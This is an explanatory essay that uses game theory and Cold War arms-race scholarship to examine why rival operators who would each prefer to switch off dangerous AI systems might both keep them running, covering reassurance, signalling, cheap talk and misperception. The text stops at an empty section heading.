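# Reassurance and mistaken beliefs about rivals in decisions to switch off AI

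## How can two rivals who both want to switch off AI keep it running?

Whether a company or government switches off a dangerous AI system can depend on what it expects its rivals to do. Suppose two operators, A and B, each run a powerful AI system. Each believes that the two systems could cause a catastrophe, and each is privately willing to switch off if the other does the same. Neither wants to switch off alone, because the other would gain customers, revenue or a military advantage, and much of the danger would remain. If A and B hold certain beliefs about each other, both will leave their systems on even though each would prefer both off.

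Political scientists and economists have studied problems like this since the 1950s, mostly with weapons in place of AI. They use "reassurance" to mean action intended to convince a rival that one will not exploit its restraint. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can be used to work out when reassurance could help A and B. In their game, each operator can either stop, which means switching the AI system off, or run, which means keeping it operating. If both stop, the outcome is a joint stop.

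### Two games with the same two moves

The best-known candidate explanation is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tested it on colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners under pressure to confess. In the AI version, each operator most wants to run its AI while the other stops. Its second choice is for both to stop, its third is for both to run, and its last is to stop alone. Operator A does better by running whether B stops or runs, so A runs, and B reasons the same way. They end up with their third choice, although they would have had their second if both had stopped.

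An assurance game changes only the top of the order, putting a joint stop first and running alone second. It is also commonly called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together but go hungry if one of them leaves his post to chase a rabbit. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) borrowed the story in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Katzke and Futerman (2024), who write about competition to build superintelligent AI, call the game a trust dilemma. In chicken, as Oye (1985) describes it in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, running alone is again the best outcome but both running is the worst, so an operator certain that its rival will run would rather stop.

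The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game differ in what the players want, which a rival cannot observe directly. Game theorists call a player's private preferences its type. A trustworthy type would stop if it were confident its rival would stop, while an exploiting type would keep running even if it knew its rival had stopped. The economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, call these types "normal" and "bad" and treat the pairing as the standard set-up for studying mistrust. The numbers below are illustrative, and higher numbers mark outcomes the operator prefers.

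| Outcome for the operator | Trustworthy type (assurance preferences) | Exploiting type (prisoner's dilemma preferences) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint stop | 4 | 3 |
| It runs alone | 3 | 5 |
| Both run | 1 | 1 |
| It stops alone | 0 | 0 |

Two exploiting types who meet are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the only stable outcome is that both run. An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither player could do better by changing only its own move. Two trustworthy types have two stable outcomes, one where both stop and one where both run. If both had stopped, an operator that switched back on would lower its payoff from 4 to 3, and if both were running, an operator that switched off alone would lower its payoff from 1 to 0. So two trustworthy operators can keep running indefinitely, even though both would be better off if both stopped.

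### How much trust a stop requires

Let p be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will stop. If A is a trustworthy type, its expected payoffs are:

- from stopping: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p
- from running: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

For a trustworthy type, stopping is better when 4p is greater than 1 + 2p, which means p is above 1/2, so it stops only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to stop. For an exploiting type, the expected payoff is 3p from stopping and 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p from running. Running is better by 1 + p for every value of p, so an exploiting type won't stop even if it is certain that its rival will.

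The result agrees with the general formula that Acemoglu and Wolitzky derive. They set the payoff from mutual restraint at 1 and from mutual conflict at 0. They write g for the payoff from aggression against a restrained rival and l for the loss from restraint against an aggressive one. Mutual restraint can be stable only if each side thinks the probability that the other is a bad type is at most (1 − g)/(1 − g + l). Subtracting 1 from the trustworthy type's payoffs and dividing by 3 puts them on this scale. This gives g = 2/3 and l = 1/3, so the cutoff is again 1/2.

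The threshold of one half depends on the payoffs in the table. Jervis thought the harm from being exploited was the main driver of such situations. If stopping alone were worth −4 instead of 0, a trustworthy type would need p above 5/6 to stop. In Jervis's example, a hunter who will starve if he misses a meal may go after the rabbit even though he prefers venison and highly trusts his companions. If a joint stop were worth 8 instead of 4, with everything else as in the table, the threshold would fall to 1/6.

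The threshold also applies to what B will do, which may differ from what B wants. Suppose A is 80 per cent sure that B is trustworthy, but thinks a trustworthy B would trust A enough to stop only 60 per cent of the time. Then p is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and A runs. A's guess about B's trust in A is a second-order belief, a belief about what the other side believes. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give a starker example of why a joint stop needs trust on both sides. Everybody knows that A is trustworthy, but A thinks B is probably an exploiting type. A will run, and B can foresee this, so B runs too, even if B is trustworthy.

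### The perceptual dilemma

The psychologist Scott Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, gave a name to the case in which the mistrust is mutual and mistaken. He was writing about the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, which earlier theorists had usually treated as a prisoner's dilemma, and he supported his alternative with surveys of politicians. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, lists three conditions for a perceptual dilemma. With stopping and running in place of disarming and arming, they are:

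1. Both sides prefer a joint stop to every other outcome.
2. Both sides want above all to avoid stopping while the other runs.
3. Each side believes that the other would most like to run alone.

The first two conditions describe trustworthy types. The third is a false belief that both sides hold. The table shows the true game beside the game each operator thinks it is playing. In each pair, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

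| Moves | True payoffs | As A sees them | As B sees them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 4, 4 | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| A stops, B runs | 0, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A runs, B stops | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Both run | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In A's column, B appears to do better by running whatever A does (5 against 3 if A stops, 1 against 0 if A runs), so A expects B to run. A would then get 0 for stopping and 1 for running, so A runs. B reasons the same way about A and also runs. Each gets 1, but would have got 4 if both had stopped.

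Each operator reasons correctly and knows its own preferences, but has filled in the wrong numbers for the other. The game in A's column differs slightly from an ordinary prisoner's dilemma because A does not want to run alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this variant a "common knowledge" prisoner's dilemma, in which one player has a reason to run whatever happens, and the other runs because it foresees this. In a perceptual dilemma, each side sees itself as the second player.

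Plous's third condition is stronger than this result requires, because A does not have to be certain that B is an exploiting type. If A puts the chance at 60 per cent, p cannot be higher than 40 per cent, and A keeps AI running. A may also doubt B for reasons other than B's preferences. Jervis points out that a hunter who wants the stag may still leave his post because he fears that a companion has misunderstood the situation or cannot resist a passing rabbit. He adds that governments also worry that a rival that is content now may later have new leaders.

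### Why running reveals little about preferences

An outside observer who sees A and B both running their systems can't tell from that alone whether they are two exploiting types or two trustworthy types in a perceptual dilemma. Oye adds a third possibility that students of cooperation tend to forget, which he calls deadlock. At least one side may prefer both running to both stopping, so the two have no shared interest in stopping that mistrust could frustrate. Following the political scientist Harrison Wagner, Oye advises considering deadlock first when one observes conflict. This is a fair warning against assuming that rivals who keep running always want to stop.

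How much A should learn from seeing B run depends on how frightened A thinks a well-meaning B could be. Suppose A begins with even odds that B is an exploiting type, who would run for certain. If a trustworthy B would also run for certain, given how little it trusts A, then seeing B run leaves the odds even. If a trustworthy B would run eight times in ten, the probability that B is an exploiting type rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or about 56 per cent. But if A imagines that a trustworthy B would run only one time in ten, the probability A assigns rises to about 91 per cent. An operator that regards itself as obviously harmless will tend to underestimate B's fear, and will then mistake B's caution for a wish to exploit.

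Internal papers can be just as hard to interpret. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railway building near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared three cases: Britain building alone, Russia building alone, and both building. It favoured building. It omitted the fourth case, in which neither side builds, so a reader cannot tell whether the author would have liked that one best.

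Because fear and ambition lead to the same move, analysts have sometimes treated them as interchangeable. In *Deterrence*, S. M. Amadae (2015) describes how the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling started by assuming that both superpowers wanted peaceful coexistence. He still chose the prisoner's dilemma over the assurance game, because the stakes were high and each side was uncertain of the other's intentions. Amadae objects that this made it seem normal for a state seeking security to want most of all to exploit its rival. The objection has force, because although the substitution does little harm when forecasting what two mistrustful states will do, it is badly misleading about what might change their behaviour. A trustworthy type will stop once p passes 1/2, whereas no value of p would make a player in a prisoner's dilemma stop. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races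 and Negotiations*, make the corresponding point that diplomacy before the decision can be useful when the players probably have assurance preferences, but is useless when each is known to gain from attacking whatever the other does.

### Spirals and signals

Even if A learns little about B from the fact that B keeps its AI system running, that system may still make A less safe. Jervis calls a situation a security dilemma when many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy also threatened any country with a coast or colonies. Likewise, an operator that keeps its AI system on purely as insurance still leaves its rival facing a running system. A spiral occurs when each side's precautions confirm the other's fears and prompt further precautions.

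Stopping is far more informative, because an exploiting type never stops in the one-shot game above. An operator that sees its rival stop can therefore be sure of the rival's type, but the rival risks getting 0 by stopping. A signal is any act or statement from which the other side might learn one's type. Cheap talk is a signal that anyone can send without loss or commitment. A costly signal is an act that an exploiting type would lose or risk too much by imitating. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that costly signals can reassure a rival if trustworthy actors are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

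### From weapons and AI development to switching off

Most of this theory comes from work on arms, and the newer work on AI is nearly all about developing more capable systems. Researchers have not agreed on which game applies to AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), starts from a single-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous to both countries that states that want to survive face an assurance game.

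Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, fit both possibilities into a single model. Two states choose between racing towards superintelligence, at an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and pausing its development. The outcome depends largely on how much harm each state thinks a loss of control would do, relative to the prize for winning. If the expected harm is small enough, racing is the only stable outcome, which they call Preemption and which is most likely when the two states are close to level. In a middle range, the harm is great enough to make a joint pause attractive but not great enough to make pausing alone worthwhile, so each state would pause if the other did but race if the other raced. This is an assurance game, which they call Trust. If the expected harm is greater still, each would pause whatever the other did, and mistrust would no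 longer matter. Which of these cases describes real AI rivals is an empirical question.

A pause in development also differs from a stop as defined here because it leaves existing systems in service. So does pacing, which means slowing improvement in capabilities without halting development. An operator that switches off a running system gives up whatever that system is doing for it now, as well as any future lead. The argument has the same structure for switching off AI as for missiles and research programmes, but the payoffs, and therefore the level of trust that a stop would require, may be different.

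## How does doubt about a rival's wishes spread until everyone runs?

An operator's doubts about its rival grow or shrink with what the rival does. Suppose A's rival, B, already keeps its AI system running, and now moves it to a larger data centre and connects it to more networks. A has to judge whether B is frightened or greedy. If B is frightened, a threat from A will frighten it more. If B is greedy, an offer from A to switch off part of A's system may encourage B to press A to switch off the rest. Nearly all the theory about how such judgements go wrong concerns armaments.

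### Two models of the same behaviour

Jervis set out two opposed accounts in a 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* gives short definitions of both. In the spiral model, punishment leads to conflict. A state threatens or penalises its rival, expecting better behaviour. The rival becomes angrier or more afraid and behaves worse, so the state concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder. Two states with only minor differences can end up at war this way.

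In the deterrence model, concessions lead to conflict. A state gives way, hoping to satisfy its rival, but the rival thinks its threats worked and makes further demands. When the state finally decides to stand firm, the rival doesn't believe its warnings and goes too far.

Under the spiral model, A should therefore be conciliatory by showing that its system is no danger to B and offering to stop if B does. Under the deterrence model, A should be firm, which means it keeps running its system and makes clear what B stands to lose. B's move to a larger data centre is consistent with both models. They differ in whether they assume B is a trustworthy type, as in a spiral, or an exploiting type that must be deterred.

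Historians use a different war to illustrate each model. Many blame the arms race before 1914 on mutual distrust between Britain and Germany. According to Jervis, British leaders in the 1930s had partly absorbed that lesson, which inclined them to think that Hitler wanted only to settle limited grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany that was content with its position, but it helped to destroy Europe. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) notes that both overestimating and underestimating hostility have led to war. He adds that even hindsight may not settle which error occurred. A leader who thought a rival was probably aggressive may have judged the odds well even if the rival was in fact peaceful, and scholars still can't be sure that Britain read Germany correctly before 1914.

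The handout lists conditions that favour threats or conciliation. Threats are safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because it is only probing to see whether others have noticed. Conciliation may be safer with an aggressor that sincerely believes it has been wronged. Concessions are more dangerous when the rival is strong, or when they help it take more later. The last condition could well apply to AI, since an operator that runs its system alone may use the customers and revenue it gains to pay for a stronger one.

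There is also reason to doubt that spirals explain every rivalry. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, the historian Francis Gavin recalls his surprise that Jervis argued in a later article that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War.

### When a side does not know that others fear it

States caught in a spiral have trouble noticing it. Jervis describes two linked failures of empathy. A state assumes its rival knows that the state's arms are purely defensive. It then concludes that a rival who arms in response, or even objects, must be planning aggression, because the rival has nothing to fear.

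His example is a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty. Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation contemplating an attack had cause to fear the treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, citing the biblical warning about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. Connally then compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. By this reasoning, any Soviet protest would confirm Soviet guilt. An AI company would make the same mistake if it took a competitor's alarm about the company's well-guarded system as proof that the competitor had hostile plans.

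The MIT OpenCourseWare handout gives a psychological explanation. Leaders underestimate how aggressive their own conduct is and believe that circumstances, above all the other side's behaviour, forced them to act this way. They also assume that the other side knows this, so they see the hostility they have provoked as unprovoked malice. In *Three Types of Spirals*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera cites the American advance towards the Yalu River, on China's border, in 1950, when the United States failed to realise that China saw a vital interest in keeping American forces far away.

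Van Evera distinguishes such blunders from spirals in which nobody has misunderstood anything. A state may know that its precautions threaten others and expect a hostile response, yet see no other way to be safe. Explaining each side's fears to the other could end a spiral caused by a blunder, but it would help much less if two operators already understand each other's fears and have no safe way to stop.

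Suspicion can grow without bias. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd, 1997) models an arms race between states that reason without error. Each state is either a security seeker or greedy, and its private intelligence about the other leaves it either trusting or fearful. Each is therefore unsure what its rival wants and what its rival believes about it. The states choose whether to build arms, and each can draw conclusions from the other's choice. Striking first gives a state an advantage, and without that advantage two security seekers would be in no danger of fighting each other.

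In the equilibrium where a spiral occurs, greedy states and fearful security seekers build arms, while trusting security seekers refrain. Suppose, for illustration, that A and B are both fearful security seekers. Each starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is greedy, and that 30 per cent of security seekers are fearful enough to build. When A sees B build, A's estimate of the probability that B is greedy rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 45 per cent. B reaches the same figure after seeing A build. Both have reasoned correctly from what they knew, and each now thinks the other is more than twice as likely to be greedy as before.

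The jump is larger if A underestimates how much others fear it, as an operator that considers itself obviously harmless would. Correcting that second-order belief would prevent much of A's alarm, even if A learned nothing new about B's wishes. But B would still be afraid and would still build.

In this equilibrium, a state that refrains from building arms shows that it is a security seeker, so suspicion can also fall. Kydd finds that the states most likely to refrain to show they are peaceful are weak states and those that would lose especially heavily from arms races and war.

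### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Suspicion grows in Kydd's model because peaceful and greedy states build the same arms, though they need not always do so. Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether defence has the advantage, meaning that territory is easier to hold than to take, and on whether the weapons and policies that protect a state also enable it to attack.

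| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive measures look like offensive ones** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors. | A security dilemma exists, but both sides may be able to be safe enough. |
| **Defensive measures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. An aggressor's build-up gives warning. | Doubly stable. |

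When defence has the advantage, a state can answer its rival's build-up with a smaller one, and the rival's next response can be smaller still, so the race dies down. When attack has the advantage, no state can safely wait for clear evidence that its rival is hostile. Beliefs about which has the advantage matter as much as the facts. Before 1914 most European leaders thought that the side that struck first would win quickly. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favoured defence. Jervis remarks that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of attacking.

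When defensive measures look different from offensive ones, peaceful states can recognise one another by what they build. For example, nuclear missiles on submarines can destroy cities in retaliation, but they are not the main weapon for hunting submarines, so each side can build more of them without endangering the other's submarines. Land-based missiles are much harder to interpret because they can be used either to retaliate or to destroy the enemy's missiles in a first strike.

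Diplomats between the wars spent a great deal of time on the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought it depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, answered that some weapons were plainly offensive or plainly defensive, although nobody could draw a fine line between the two.

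AI seems to fall nearer the dangerous corner of the table. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI could strengthen computer security but is also a potent tool for breaking it. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise. Some analysts they cite fear that AI will favour attackers, for instance by helping to locate missile submarines. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they also cite, expects countermeasures to prevent this. They write about the race between the United States and China to build more capable AI, but the difficulty of telling protection from threat also applies to a system that is already running. If B says it keeps its AI on to defend its networks, A will have trouble checking.

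The other variable would most affect what happens to an operator that stops alone. Jervis observes that a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. If A could switch its system back on within hours and recover everything it had lost, it could risk stopping on much weaker evidence about B.

### How a few exploiting types can make everyone run

If Kydd's greedy states are rare enough, security seekers have no reason to arm. Baliga and Sjöström show that this reassurance no longer holds when preferences vary by degrees. In their model, each side privately knows its own cost of arming, which can fall anywhere within a range. The cost can include money, moral reluctance and the other goals a leader has to give up, minus any private benefit, such as prestige. The two sides' costs are independent, so neither side can use its own cost to estimate the other's.

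For AI, let c be an operator's private cost of keeping its system on. An operator that earns a lot from its system, or enjoys the prestige, has a low c. A joint stop is worth 0. An operator that runs alone gains 0.1 but pays c, one that runs alongside its rival just pays c, and one that stops alone loses 0.9. If q is the chance that the rival runs, the expected payoffs are:

- from running: 0.1(1 − q) − c
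- from stopping: −0.9q

Running is better when c is below 0.1(1 − q) + 0.9q, which equals 0.1 + 0.8q. An operator with c below 0.1 runs even when q is zero, so it is an exploiting type. All other operators prefer a joint stop to running alone.

Suppose first that c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.85. About 12 per cent of types are exploiting, and both sides know this. An operator with a cost of 0.15 would stop if its rival were certain to stop too. But the rival has a 12 per cent chance of being an exploiting type, which raises the threshold to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.12, or about 0.19. So an operator with a cost of 0.15 runs as a precaution, and every other type below 0.19 runs too. Now 23 per cent of types run, which raises the threshold to 0.28, and so on. The table shows these steps and compares them with a case in which costs range from 0 to 1.

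| Step of reasoning | Costs 0 to 0.85: types below this run | Share that runs | Costs 0 to 1: types below this run | Share that runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 12% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 23% | 0.18 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.28 | 33% | 0.24 | 24% |
| 4 | 0.37 | 43% | 0.30 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 52% | 0.34 | 34% |
| 11 | 0.83 | 97% | 0.46 | 46% |
| 12 | every type | 100% | 0.47 | 47% |
| Limit | every type | 100% | 0.50 | 50% |

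Each operator can reason through these steps before either has acted. With costs up to 0.85, the reasoning leads every operator to run, including those that find running most costly and would gain most from a joint stop. With costs up to 1, the threshold never passes 0.5, so half of all types stop and a quarter of pairs reach a joint stop.

The share of exploiting types is nearly the same in both cases, at 12 and 10 per cent, so the difference must come from the types with the highest costs. An operator that is certain its rival will run loses 0.9 by stopping and c by running. If no cost is higher than 0.85, every type would then run. If costs go up to 1, the top 10 per cent would still stop. A rival can therefore never be more than 90 per cent likely to run, which lowers the threshold above which types stop to 0.82. Repeating the argument lowers it to 0.76 and eventually to 0.5, where it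 meets the threshold that was climbing from below. The two cases divide at a top cost of 0.9, which is the loss from stopping alone.

Baliga and Sjöström assume that every cost is lower than the loss from stopping alone, which rules out operators that would stop regardless. Their general test, the multiplier condition, multiplies that loss by the share of types whose cost is no higher than a given c. If the result is at least c for every c in the range, everyone runs. With costs up to 0.85, the result is 0.9c/0.85, which is more than c, so the condition holds. With costs up to 1, the result is 0.9c, which is less than c, so the condition fails.

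When the condition holds, even a tiny proportion of exploiting types is enough to make everyone run. If the gain from running alone were 0.02 instead of 0.1, only 2.4 per cent of types with costs up to 0.85 would be exploiting, but everyone would still run. The result is more disturbing than the perceptual dilemma Plous described, because neither operator has to believe that its rival is probably an exploiting type. Each can be 97 per cent sure that the other would prefer a joint stop and still keep its system on.

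The result depends on how uncertain the operators are about each other's costs. If low-cost types are rare enough, an operator with a moderately high cost is unlikely to meet one, and the contagion dies out. The same happens if each side knows the other's cost to within a narrow margin.

Contagion can also be avoided if just one side's preferences are common knowledge, meaning that both sides know them, both know that both know, and so on. In the example with costs up to 0.85, suppose B's preferences are common knowledge and its cost is above 0.19. B can then stop, expecting only an exploiting A to run, and every other type of A can stop too. About 77 per cent of possible Bs have costs that high. Both sides running is still a stable outcome, so disclosure makes a joint stop possible but doesn't guarantee it. Disclosure by one side is enough here because exploiting types are so rare.

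Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that they assume mutual distrust is the problem, so their model can't be used to decide between the spiral and deterrence models. It also requires players to follow the argument through a dozen steps. Real operators might give up sooner, or run at the first sign of doubt.

### When cheap talk can prevent the race

If A and B told each other that they would like to stop, their words would carry no information. Every type, including an exploiting type, is better off if its rival stops, so all of them would say whatever was most likely to persuade it. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the simplest scheme fails. If every operator with a cost below some level gave an aggressive message and every operator above it gave a conciliatory one, A and B would both run for certain.

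They do find a more complicated equilibrium in which talk works. Operators fall into three groups according to their cost of running, and each announces either "Dove" or "Hawk" before choosing:

- *Very tough* types have the lowest costs and include all the exploiting types. They say Dove and then run.
- *Fairly tough* types have slightly higher costs. They say Hawk.
- *Normal* types have the highest costs. They say Dove, and stop if they hear Dove in return.

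Both sides stop if both say Hawk, and both run if one says Hawk and the other says Dove. Two Hawk messages lead to a joint stop because only fairly tough types say Hawk in this equilibrium, and they are willing to stop if their rival will. They most want to avoid a mismatch, and saying Hawk guarantees that the two sides will do the same thing. A normal type cares more about reducing the chance that its rival runs, so it says Dove and accepts some risk of exploitation.

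Talk helps only because fairly tough operators could send the conciliatory message, Dove, but choose not to. A normal operator that hears Dove therefore knows that its rival is either normal or very tough, with no types in between through which doubt could spread. If very tough types are rare enough, stopping is worth the risk.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that as the gain from running alone shrinks towards zero, the probability that both sides stop in this equilibrium approaches one. Without talk, both would certainly run. However, the gain may have to be quite small for this equilibrium to exist. In the example with costs up to 0.85, a gain of 0.1 is slightly too large, and no division into three groups satisfies their equations. With a gain of 0.02, about 29 per cent of types are very tough, 5 per cent fairly tough and 66 per cent normal. Talk then raises the chance of a joint stop from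 zero to about 44 per cent, but in another 38 per cent of pairs a normal operator stops while a very tough one runs alone.

Cheap talk cannot remove that last risk. Baliga and Sjöström show that in any equilibrium where talk sometimes prevents a race, exploiting types sometimes arm against a peaceful rival, because they would never choose to reveal themselves. They compare the very tough type to Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to keep. There is also always an equilibrium in which each side ignores what the other says.

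### Must rivals assume the worst?

Offensive realists, international relations theorists such as John Mearsheimer, Dale Copeland and Sebastian Rosato, think this kind of calculation is too optimistic. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) summarises their argument that states can almost never be confident of one another's intentions, and that no higher authority will protect a state that guesses wrong. They conclude that a state must act as if it were certain that its rivals were hostile, however unlikely that may be.

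They also doubt that restraint could change anyone's mind. A frightened but peaceful state won't take a step that would leave it exposed. But if a step is safe enough for that state to take, a hostile state can take it too and wait for a better moment to attack.

In the AI example, this means setting q to 1. Every operator with a cost below 0.9 would run at once, without any contagion. The argument is strongest where one mistake could be permanent. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who believe that the first country to build superintelligence could take over the world. A government that believed a rival's running system could do this would be reluctant to stop just because the odds were favourable.

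One reply is that assuming the worst can leave an operator worse off. In the case where costs range up to 1 and half of all types run, an operator with a cost of 0.7 expects to lose 0.45 by stopping and 0.65 by running, so it should stop. If it assumed the worst, it would run and lose more on average. If everyone assumed the worst, 90 per cent of types would run instead of half, and the share of pairs that reached a joint stop would fall from 25 per cent to 1 per cent. Yoder and Haynes report that the political scientist Charles Glaser and others make a similar point about arms, arguing that gambling on cooperation can be less risky than guaranteeing a hostile spiral with a state that may be peaceful.

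Critics also say that offensive realists contradict themselves. They describe states as rational, but a rational state can't ignore evidence about its rival. Restraint can be such evidence, because a state that wants to exploit its rival gives up the gains of exploitation when it shows restraint, and so gives up more than a trustworthy state does. Acharya and Ramsay defended offensive realism with a formal model in 2013, but Yoder and Haynes object that the states in their model can communicate only through cheap talk.

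This reply refutes the claim that rational states must always assume the worst, but it doesn't show that they will usually be able to cooperate. When Baliga and Sjöström's multiplier condition holds and the operators can't communicate, everyone runs, as an offensive realist would predict, even though nobody has assumed the worst. Better information could still help these operators, whereas a government committed to worst-case assumptions would disregard it. Yoder and Haynes allow that offensive realism may still describe how real leaders think, even if it fails as an account of how rational ones should. Whether it does describe them is an empirical question, as the political scientist Stephen Brooks pointed out in 1997.

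## Have rivals misjudged each other's preferences before?

Showing that rivals have misjudged each other requires evidence of what each side wanted and what the other side thought it wanted. An ordinary opinion poll provides only part of this. In a Washington Post-ABC News poll in the early 1980s, Americans favoured an immediate nuclear freeze by both superpowers by nearly 3 to 1, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The public, the President, the arms race*, but most were also sure that the Soviet Union would violate it. A trustworthy side with little trust in its rival would answer this way, but a poll of Americans can't show whether their fear was mistaken. A freeze would also have left existing weapons in place, so it resembles a pause in AI development more than a decision to switch AI off.

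Researchers who have asked about both sides have mostly studied nuclear weapons and the military rivalry between the United States and China. Their results show how people judge rivals in general, and are only indirectly relevant to switching off a running AI system.

### What politicians said about the nuclear arms race

Plous proposed the perceptual dilemma in a 1985 study, for which he surveyed the US Senate. He used "surrogate Soviet political elites" in place of Soviet leaders, and also reviewed public statements by American and Soviet politicians. He concluded that a perceptual dilemma probably described the arms race better than a prisoner's dilemma did.

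Politicians have good reason to say they want peace even if they don't, so a researcher who trusts their answers can overstate how badly a rival has misjudged them. Suppose that 60 per cent of a country's politicians prefer mutual disarmament, and that three quarters of the rest would claim to. Then 90 per cent would say they prefer it, but only 67 per cent of those (0.6/0.9) would mean it. If the rival believes that only 40 per cent prefer mutual disarmament, the researcher would report an error of 50 percentage points when the real error is 20.

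Another problem is that the stand-ins could only estimate what Soviet leaders wanted. If they were too charitable, senators who had judged the Soviet Union correctly would appear to have misjudged it. Public declarations don't show what leaders wanted, because leaders can easily claim preferences they don't hold. Private records of what they told their advisers would be a better check, although these may leave out the crucial comparison, as the British railway memorandum of 1903 did.

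Legislators in third countries have less reason to flatter either superpower. In a 1993 study, Plous asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate the preferences of Soviet and American leaders, and he presented the results as further evidence of a perceptual dilemma. But in an Australian survey published in 1990, respondents from the federal parliament, the Chamber of Commerce, the army and peace groups saw a prisoner's dilemma more often than a perceptual dilemma. The groups differed, but respondents often regarded both superpowers as aggressive and thought a nuclear war was not unlikely. Outsiders have to infer preferences largely from conduct, so these surveys measure how the rivalry looked from abroad.

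Plous accepts that American and Soviet preferences resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, and argues only that a perceptual dilemma had become the better description. If he is right, the mistake may not have required any special bias. Each side could have judged the other correctly for years and then failed to notice that the other's wishes had changed, because both were still building weapons. Two AI companies could make the same mistake if years of hard competition had taught each that the other would take any advantage, and both had since become afraid of their own systems. Plous thought that a clear, time-limited series of disarmament steps could end a perceptual dilemma. In a 1987 laboratory experiment, he had compared an opening period of unconditional cooperation with simple matching.

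### Character and circumstances

People tend to attribute a rival's conduct to its character and their own to circumstances, which psychologists call the attribution error. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank (1986) applied this idea to the superpowers in *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Psychology of Power*. He wrote that each side regarded its own violent acts as regrettable necessities and similar acts by the other as signs of viciousness. Frank was interpreting the arms race and did not conduct a survey.

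Laboratory evidence for the bias is stronger, at least among Americans judging individuals. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a review of the psychology for the US Army War College, describes research in which American participants assumed that a speaker believed a political argument even though the speaker had been paid to make it. An AI company might similarly assume that a competitor's managers want to keep their system running, when they are doing so because investors would otherwise replace them.

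In a 2016 experiment, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, with Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek, presented members of the public in China and the United States with confrontations set in the South China Sea and Hawaii. Respondents in each country attributed their own side's actions to defensive motives and the other side's to offensive ones. The pattern was especially pronounced among the Chinese, who took a far more negative view of American intentions than Americans took of China's. Earlier findings might have suggested the reverse, because East Asian participants in studies of how people explain behaviour usually give more weight to circumstances. People may abandon their general habits of explanation when judging a country they regard as a threat.

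These answers show that at least one side was wrong, but not which one. If Americans consider an American deployment defensive and Chinese respondents consider it offensive, the Chinese respondents may be too suspicious, or the Americans may judge their own motives too favorably. In a perceptual dilemma, each side misjudges the other. If each side had instead judged its own motives too favorably, their fears of each other would be justified, and explaining those motives more clearly would not help.

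People can also think highly of their own country without being suspicious of a rival. The Carnegie Endowment (2015), a think tank, studied elite and public opinion in the United States and China and found substantial gaps in how Americans and Chinese saw each side's basic traits. But people who considered their own country exceptional did not necessarily denigrate the other.

Daniel Ames and colleagues came closer to Plous's design in *Mind-reading in strategic interaction* (2012). American adults said they wanted military activity in the South China Sea to de-escalate, but generally thought Chinese citizens would prefer to escalate unilaterally. This matches one half of a perceptual dilemma. Participants who felt similar to Chinese people tended to assume Chinese people shared their preferences, which psychologists call projection. Those who felt different relied more on a stereotype of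 Chinese people as competitive and eager to dominate. The researchers found the same relationship between similarity and projection in three further studies, including one where they manipulated how similar the other person seemed.

Encouraging rivals to notice what they have in common might therefore correct a false belief that the other side is greedy, but it could also create a false belief that the other side is harmless. A trustworthy operator that assumed an exploitative rival shared its wishes would switch off its own AI and leave only the rival's running.

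### Good intentions that seem obvious

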